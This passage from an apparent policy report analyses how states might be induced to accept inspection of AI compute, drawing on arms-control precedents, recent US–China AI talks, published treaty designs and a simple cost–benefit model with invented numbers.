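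The pattern still makes sense, because two states can easily send inspectors back and forth, whereas a hundred states would need thousands of pairings. A large group also benefits from a neutral office, whose verdict is harder to dismiss as politics. Two rivals can each rely on their own inspectors, with no shared agency for the other's spies to join. Argentina and Brazil are an exception. They set up a joint agency in 1991, but they feared each other less than the superpowers did.

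In the Uppsala data, all ten promises not to interfere with the other side's satellites and similar means of observation were in bilateral treaties, as were all seven bans on hiding things from them. These promises place little burden on either side and don't require access to sites. An American–Chinese version might forbid covering a data centre's cooling equipment or disguising its power lines, so that satellites could still find the data centre.

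Andersson Sundén and colleagues nonetheless think that an AI treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate. They point out that states tend not to ask for a challenge inspection when a great power protects the suspect, so they want their proposed monitoring network to trigger visits automatically. That would help when the suspect is an ally of China or the United States, but if it is China or the United States itself, its government would still have to let the inspectors in.

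They also warn that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. The Americans at Votkinsk looked for the same missile for thirteen years.

### The United States as host

American governments have asked for close inspection of others more often than they have accepted it. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars members from simply refusing a challenge inspection, but the law Congress passed in 1998 to carry it out lets the President deny a request to inspect any American facility if the visit may threaten national security. The law also bans inspectors from sending samples to a laboratory abroad and requires the government to get a warrant if an owner objects. No president has yet had to use the power to deny a challenge inspection, but any other member could pass the same law and cite the American one.

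The nuclear arrangements are similar. As a recognised nuclear power, the United States does not have to accept safeguards. In 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civil nuclear plants to the IAEA, because West Germany and Japan objected to inspections that their American competitors would escape. The agency chose only a few plants, since inspecting civil reactors proves little when a country already has nuclear weapons. But the offer helped win over states that felt the rules were unfair. The United States later signed a version of the Additional Protocol, which took effect in 2009. It excludes access to "activities with direct national security significance", and Washington alone decides which activities those are.

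In 2001 the United States also rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. American negotiators said the protocol would put national security and companies' confidential information at risk while failing to catch cheats.

These positions were carefully considered and the worries behind them are reasonable, but the precedent they set would ruin inspections of AI compute. Leading American AI companies sell to the Defense Department, so a president could call almost any large data centre a security site. China could do the same, and each side could then close exactly the halls that the other most wanted to see. New START offers a better model. Its inspectors went to nuclear missile bases, which are as sensitive as any place in either country, and the two governments protected their secrets by covering equipment and limiting inspectors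 to a narrow question instead of keeping them out.

### Trump and Xi on AI

The United States and China began official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this as the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI up to then, and Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* reports that it took more than a year to negotiate. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American president. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) notes that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks after a gap of more than two years.

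At their Washington summit in September 2026, the US and Chinese leaders agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and a regular dialogue that would meet by November. Both governments confirmed this in their own statements (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House did not explain which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026; "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI). By mid-November, neither government had told the public who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

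On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how each country tests advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action that AI recommends or plans, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The promise would be extremely hard to inspect, because inspectors can't tell from a chip or a building whether an officer approved a strike.

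The same day, Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration that promises dialogue on nuclear risks but does not mention AI or verification (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). According to the Arms Control Association, Xi left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will discuss arms control. The omission may be a small opening, or it may only be politeness from a host. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December in Miami.

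Some Chinese specialists think narrow steps are the right place to start. A scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina called a sweeping framework between the two countries "unrealistic" and preferred technical exchanges on testing, joint exercises and ways to report incidents. But none of these measures would teach either government how to host an inspection visit, and all of them rely on each side's own account of what happened.

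### What each government has said about outside checks

China's fullest statement is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which its government published in October 2023. It backs talks at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI and calls for testing AI systems according to their risk, but it proposes no inspectors. It also insists on respect for national sovereignty and opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", by which it chiefly means American export controls. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces the official account of the Shenzhen meeting. In that account, Xi asked the two countries to coordinate against security risks and keep AI under human control, but he proposed no way to check that either was doing so.

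The American position is more openly hostile to international bodies. At the same meetings in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". But *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, recommends checking the location of American chips abroad and monitoring their buyers more closely. The administration proposes no foreign verification of chips in the United States.

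China would lose less by offering to join an inspection scheme than by hosting inspections, and its support for a UN institution commits it to very little until someone drafts the institution's powers. Washington's refusal is clearer but may be easier to bargain over. Presidents who disliked treaties have signed them when they wanted something from the other side, as Reagan did.

It is less obvious what either state wants enough to accept inspection. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent said in May that he doubted there would be AI talks if China were ahead, and that the United States would spread its own practices to the world. In November he said that China was probably many years behind in chips. A government that believes this will place little value on seeing inside Chinese data centres and a high value on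 keeping its own closed. He also complained that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used for cyberattacks, and that kind of fear could raise M.

### Auditors on the companies' payroll

The closest thing to outside scrutiny of the leading American developers is domestic. On 29 September 2026 companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before there are agreed standards to audit against.

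An auditor has reasons to go easy on a company that chooses and pays it. In financial accounting, American law addresses this by having the PCAOB inspect the auditors, but the accord had no published equivalent by early December. The accord's auditors also work under a commitment to the American government, so Beijing could not rely on their findings. The audits do get six companies used to outsiders asking for records, which lowers one part of C. If the standards covered chip inventories and the size of training runs, the companies would also have to keep the kind of records a foreign inspector would ask for.

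The United States and the Soviet Union set up their emergency hotline in 1963 but did not station resident inspectors in each other's territory until 1988. For most of the years between, they relied on satellites and argued about on-site inspections. The United States and China could move much faster, especially after a serious accident with an AI system. But they have only just agreed on a hotline, and they do not yet have any limit on AI that an inspector could check.

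## Combining the inducements for AI compute

Researchers have proposed several kinds of agreement to limit the dangers of AI. Each relies mainly on a different inducement, so it works better with some states than others.

### The published designs

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using access to markets as the inducement. An international organisation would certify countries, rather than companies, for how well they regulate AI. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. Civil aviation already has a similar system, in which a United Nations agency audits how each country oversees its airlines, and the American regulator can ban the airlines of a country that falls short.

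The organisation might also refuse to certify a country until it wrote the trade limits into its own law. Punishing a state that breaks an agreement usually requires a government willing to accept the burden, and most governments would rather leave that to someone else. If the limits are in law, the punishment follows unless members agree to change the rule. Trager and colleagues cite a review of international treaties that found those tied to trade and finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. However, governments may choose such ties for treaties they already intend to keep.

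The main objection is that one large market could wreck the scheme by leaving, because other members would then have less reason to stay. Trager and colleagues accept this risk and suggest starting with a small group of willing states, perhaps only asking members to adopt the trade limits. But a small group has less market access to withhold, so outsiders would feel less pressure to join.

Certification also assumes that each country has a working regulator to audit. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eleven of the twenty had provisions in all four areas of governance it covered, but these seldom placed binding duties on the companies that build the models. The bodies responsible for AI were generally not the ones with enforcement powers. Trager and colleagues propose that the organisation itself monitor companies in any country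 that asks. Aviation has a precedent for outside help, as experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went to Kyrgyzstan to train its officials after an audit in 2016.

Countries with leading AI companies would inspect those companies themselves, and foreign officials would judge only the regulator's work. This would keep C, the cost of access, low. But the United States would have to take a Chinese regulator's word about Chinese companies, so M, the value of seeing the other side inspected, would also be low.

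A second design rewards countries that join a safety agreement. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes how states with leading AI companies could share computing power, access to models or money with them. For poor countries the reward could be substantial. In early 2025, moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month, or 17 per cent of average monthly output per person in Ethiopia, although prices were falling fast.

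The most important objection for inspection is coercion. A powerful state could block a technology that a country would otherwise have obtained through ordinary trade, then offer to unblock it in return for concessions. Or it could wait until the country's public services depended on a foreign model, then threaten to switch the model off. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, likewise argue that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences who gets the benefits of AI.

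Dennis and colleagues reply that recipients should help design the scheme, that donors should start with low-risk help such as internet infrastructure, and that promises need credible assurances. They don't say in detail what those assurances would be. *Sharing the AI Windfall* also calls credibility a key challenge for such deals. Rich countries have a poor record on foreign aid, and in 2023 only five of 31 exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7 per cent of national income.

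A third design is a complete draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold. Owners of more than 16 H100-class chips would have to keep them in declared, monitored buildings. Normally only members could buy AI chips, which the draft calls "a positive incentive to join". Even members would need the consent of both the United States and China to get chipmaking machines, because a state might join, build factories and then leave.

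The treaty also has inducements for companies. A government could buy their chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who moved their chips into a monitored building. States that kept working towards superintelligence would face sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or air strikes. After what happened in Iran, the threat of attack could make a government more anxious to hide its data centres.

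Scher and colleagues concede that neither Washington nor Beijing is worried enough to sign their draft agreement. They propose six stages, beginning with joint declarations and exchanges of information, in the hope that political support will grow. The voting rules are another weakness, because a surprise inspection needs the consent of every member of an executive council. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The draft partly makes up for this with inspectors stationed at declared sites, each side's own intelligence services, and asylum for whistleblowers.

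In the fourth design, rivals check each other through the chips. Aarne and Petrie's sealed processors would report whether a chip had followed the rules. Scher and colleagues describe harsher versions, in which each side could install a switch that permanently shuts down the other's data centres, or chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences. These devices would raise M, because each side would see what the other's chips were doing and the penalty for cheating could take effect at once.

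Few governments, however, would run their most valuable machines on equipment that a rival could turn off, and China's reaction to the H20 shows how quickly such suspicions arise. The usual reply is that rivals could design the devices together and require several parties to approve any shutdown. That would take time, since Scher and colleagues expect secure built-in controls to need two to five more years of development, though they think engineers could add them to existing chips in one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were.

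### Three kinds of state, in invented units

These designs affect different terms of the acceptance condition, qR + sS + M > C + G, so governments could combine them. The values below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

A country that imports its chips and trains nothing forbidden might lose 5 units from inspection (C) and 1 from the activity it would give up (G), and gain 10 from a supply of advanced chips (R). It accepts inspection if 10q > 6, where q is the chance it assigns to the chips arriving, so q has to exceed 0.6. A modest threat reduces the trust it needs. If refusal brings a 0.3 chance of a penalty of 10, the condition becomes 10q + 3 > 6, and q has to exceed only 0.3. But if the country thinks it has a 0.2 chance of suffering the penalty even after admitting inspectors, the threat adds only 1, and q has to exceed 0.5.

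The threat of a penalty matters more when the country can turn to another seller. Suppose it could get uninspected chips worth 4 elsewhere. The reward for accepting inspection then falls to 6, which equals the cost, so a promise of chips alone cannot persuade it. With the 0.3 chance of a penalty, it still accepts if q is above 0.5.

The next example is a poor country that hosts a few foreign-owned data centres. Its C is 3 and its G is 0. It has a 0.9 chance of gaining 5 from inspection, so its expected gain is 4.5, which exceeds C, and it is willing. It still can't admit inspectors until somebody pays for the chip register and staff it lacks. The donors have to be reliable, because the country stops being willing if it thinks its chance of getting the 5 units is below 0.6.

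A rival power is much harder to persuade. If its C is 40 and its G is 30, and the reward of 10 and penalty of 20 are both certain, it accepts only if M exceeds 40. Managed access that cuts C to 15 would lower that threshold to 15.

In these units, the reward and penalty together exactly cancel the value of the forbidden activity, so the decision depends on whether a party gains more from seeing into its rival's data centres (M) than it loses from being inspected itself (C). Managed access applies to both sides, so covering up equipment reduces what each learns about the other. Cutting C by 25 therefore helps only if M falls by less than 25. Devices that report only yes or no are attractive because they hide secrets and still give inspectors the answer they need.

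Managed access can also reduce how much each side needs to trust the other. Suppose M is 50 when the other side is sure to admit inspectors. If M is the same under managed access, the chance that the other side admits inspectors has to exceed 0.8 with full access but only 0.3 with managed access. It is generous to assume that rewards and penalties between Washington and Beijing would be certain. Without any rewards or penalties, M would have to exceed 70 with full access and 45 with managed access.

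### What to offer, and in what order

No government has published a schedule that puts these inducements in order. The one below draws on the older regimes, and its dates are illustrative.

| | Chip importer | Poor host | Rival power |
|---|---|---|---|
| First offer | A fifth of the chips it ordered, with written steps to the rest | Money for a register, a draft law and the names of local importers | Lists of data centres, exchanged on the same day |
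| Proof before more | A random count at sites the inspectors choose | A register that matches chipmakers' sales records | Counts in both countries that match the lists |
| Penalty for refusal | Deliveries stop on the day of the request, repairs and updates after 10 days | The next payment stops after 90 days | The other side closes the same sites the next day, and any eased export controls return after 30 days |
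| Who decides | An outside body reports the count, and the supplier's law fixes the result | A committee with equal numbers of donors and hosts | Each government, after a joint commission has met |
| How relief is reversed | The supplier withholds the next lot | The fund stops paying, but the host keeps its equipment | Each side undoes one step at a time, starting with the latest |

Stopping deliveries on the day of the inspection request would prevent the importer from benefiting from delay, as it can under the American 60-day policy. Deliveries should restart automatically once a count succeeds. As with Cambodia's garment quotas, only the data centres that admit inspectors should share in the reward.

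Delivery in lots also protects the importer. Suppose it admits inspectors to one fifth of its data halls for each fifth of the chips. If the supplier breaks its promise after the first lot, the importer's exposure and lost activity total 1.2 units instead of 6. The trust needed for each lot is still 0.6, but the importer can raise its estimate of the chance that the supplier will keep its promise each time a lot arrives.

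In the months before a poor host's office is running, the certifying organisation in Trager and colleagues' plan could count its chips. Suppliers could also keep the country's total below 1,000 chips, the number at which Trager and colleagues would require a data centre to hold a licence. That many H100-class chips would take about four months at full speed to reach the European threshold. A government that took the money and missed its deadlines would lose the next payment, and its limit on chips would stay in place.

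Between rivals, the first step has to burden both sides about equally. The early stages in Scher and colleagues' draft include yearly confidential statements of the location and size of data centres, and advance notice of big training runs. Joint work on inspection devices could begin at the same time. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) looks at whether joint safety research would advance a rival's AI, reveal sensitive information or give the rival chances to do harm. By those tests, a device that confirms a chip's identity is a safer joint project than one that analyses training runs.

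Rival powers also need to be able to start an inspection without the suspected government vetoing it. Under New START, each side chose which of the other's declared bases to visit. The draft treaty caps surprise inspections at 20 a year in each country, and negotiators could turn that cap into a right to make 20 visits without a vote. The inspected country would then have to break a rule openly to keep inspectors out.

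The schedule leaves open whether importers or rivals should go first. Importers are easier to persuade, and inspectors would learn to count chips in their data centres. But importers would ask why the countries with most of the chips had opened none of their own data centres, much as Brazil and Egypt object to unequal treatment over nuclear weapons. Washington could respond as Johnson did when he offered to open American civil nuclear plants to inspection. It could open a few commercial data centres to the same chip counts it asks of Malaysia, which would reveal little and make its demands easier to accept. The draft treaty puts Washington and Beijing first and expects other states to follow. That order would do more about the most dangerous training runs, but it can't start until the two least willing states agree.

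### Paying those who held out

A state that refuses inspection for long enough may get a better offer than one that agreed at once. India, for example, never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it won an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's conditions that no member of the treaty could get. Other governments could conclude that a country gains by refusing if it is important enough.

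The invented importer may put off accepting a worthwhile offer if it expects a better one. With q at 0.9, accepting today brings it 9 for a cost of 6, a gain of 3. If it expects the supplier to raise the offer to 14 next year, waiting brings 12.6 for the same cost, a gain of 6.6. It will wait unless it would lose more than 3.6 units from a year without the chips. If it expects the offer to fall to 8, waiting brings a gain of only 1.2, so it accepts now.

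Suppliers could publish an offer whose terms worsen over time, but they will be tempted to abandon it when an important state holds out. A safer rule would give every earlier member any better terms that a later one obtained. A state would then gain no advantage over earlier members by holding out, and each concession would cost the supplier more. An AI fund could also set a cut-off date, as the ozone fund did, and refuse to pay for training capacity that a state built after the talks began.

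A state that joins late should still be able to earn relief, because otherwise it would have no reason to change its mind. Its terms should be no better than those for the states that joined at the start, and it should have to pass the same counts before it gets anything.

### Promises that change

The government making the promise can also change its mind, as the United States has done over the Iran deal, the South Korean chip factories in China and its own rules on chip sales. Each reversal lowers q for everyone who hears of it. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that plans around shared benefits and then loses them could be more vulnerable than if it had never received any.

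Trager and colleagues' idea of writing penalties into law would also work for relief. A legislature could require deliveries to continue after every successful count unless it votes to stop them, so that a new president could not end them by doing nothing.

Money held by a third party would help more. Suppose the supplier deposits 4 units with a neutral bank, which pays them to the importer if it passes its inspections but the chips don't arrive. The importer then gets 10 with probability q and 4 otherwise. It accepts if 10q + 4(1 − q) > 6, so q only has to exceed 1/3 instead of 0.6. The bank would need clear rules on what counts as passing. A legislature would also have to approve the deposit, which might be the hardest part.

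One member's exit can lead others to leave. Suppose 6 of the importer's 10 units of benefit come from access to one large market. If that market leaves the agreement, the remaining 4 units can't cover an inspection cost of 6, even if every other member stays. The importer then leaves too, which makes the agreement worth less to the next state. The agreement would be more stable if several markets each offered enough to cover the cost of inspection.

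### Deadlines and the speed of training

The older regimes set deadlines in months or years. Scher and colleagues calculate how long sets of H100-class chips would take to perform 10^24 operations, the limit in their treaty.

| H100-class chips | Time to 10^24 operations |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days |
| 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | 2 years |

Under the European threshold, each run would take ten times longer, but the problem would remain. In 60 days, 1,000 chips could complete five runs that the treaty forbids. The draft's deadlines are much shorter than those of older agreements. A country would have 24 hours to open a site after the council called for a surprise inspection, 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. Even so, a site with 10,000 chips could finish four forbidden runs before the answer was due.

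The largest sites need permanent inspectors or monitoring devices, as the Americans had at Votkinsk, because any deadline that starts when a violation is suspected would be too long. The penalty has to follow from losing that presence, not from a finding of guilt. Deadlines can work for smaller sites if they are set by the site's size. The draft would have states register groups of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, more than 1,000 by day 10, more than 100 by day 100, and the rest by the second year. Each date is roughly when a group of that size could finish a forbidden run.

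The first date looks optimistic, because Epoch AI had located the buildings for only 15 per cent of the chips it counted. Scher and colleagues assume that intelligence agencies would find the large sites before the agreement began. That is a reason to start chip registers now, before there is a limit to evade.

Leaving the agreement raises the same difficulty. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond earlier treaties. The notice period is useful only if inspectors stay until the chips are handed over or disabled, because a state that expelled them on the first day could train whatever it wanted within days.

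Rules also become outdated as algorithms improve. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that some researchers would review the limit on training at least once a year and others every couple of months. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a limit left unchanged for a year would allow models that would have needed three times as much computation when governments set it. Reviewing the limit every two months would keep the gap to about 20 per cent. If the computation needed fell to a sixth each year, the gap would be sixfold with yearly reviews and about 35 per cent with reviews every two months.

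Frequent reviews are hard when rivals must consent to every change. The draft lets the head of its technical body lower a limit at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. A government could also agree in advance to a limit that falls by a fixed amount every two months unless a vote stops it.

The inducements need the same reviews. As the computation needed for a dangerous model falls, a country with a few thousand chips can do things that once took many more, so it gains more from forbidden activity. If the invented importer's G rose from 1 to 4, it would accept inspection only if q were above 0.9. An offer that was enough when the agreement began might not be enough two years later, even if the supplier had kept every promise.
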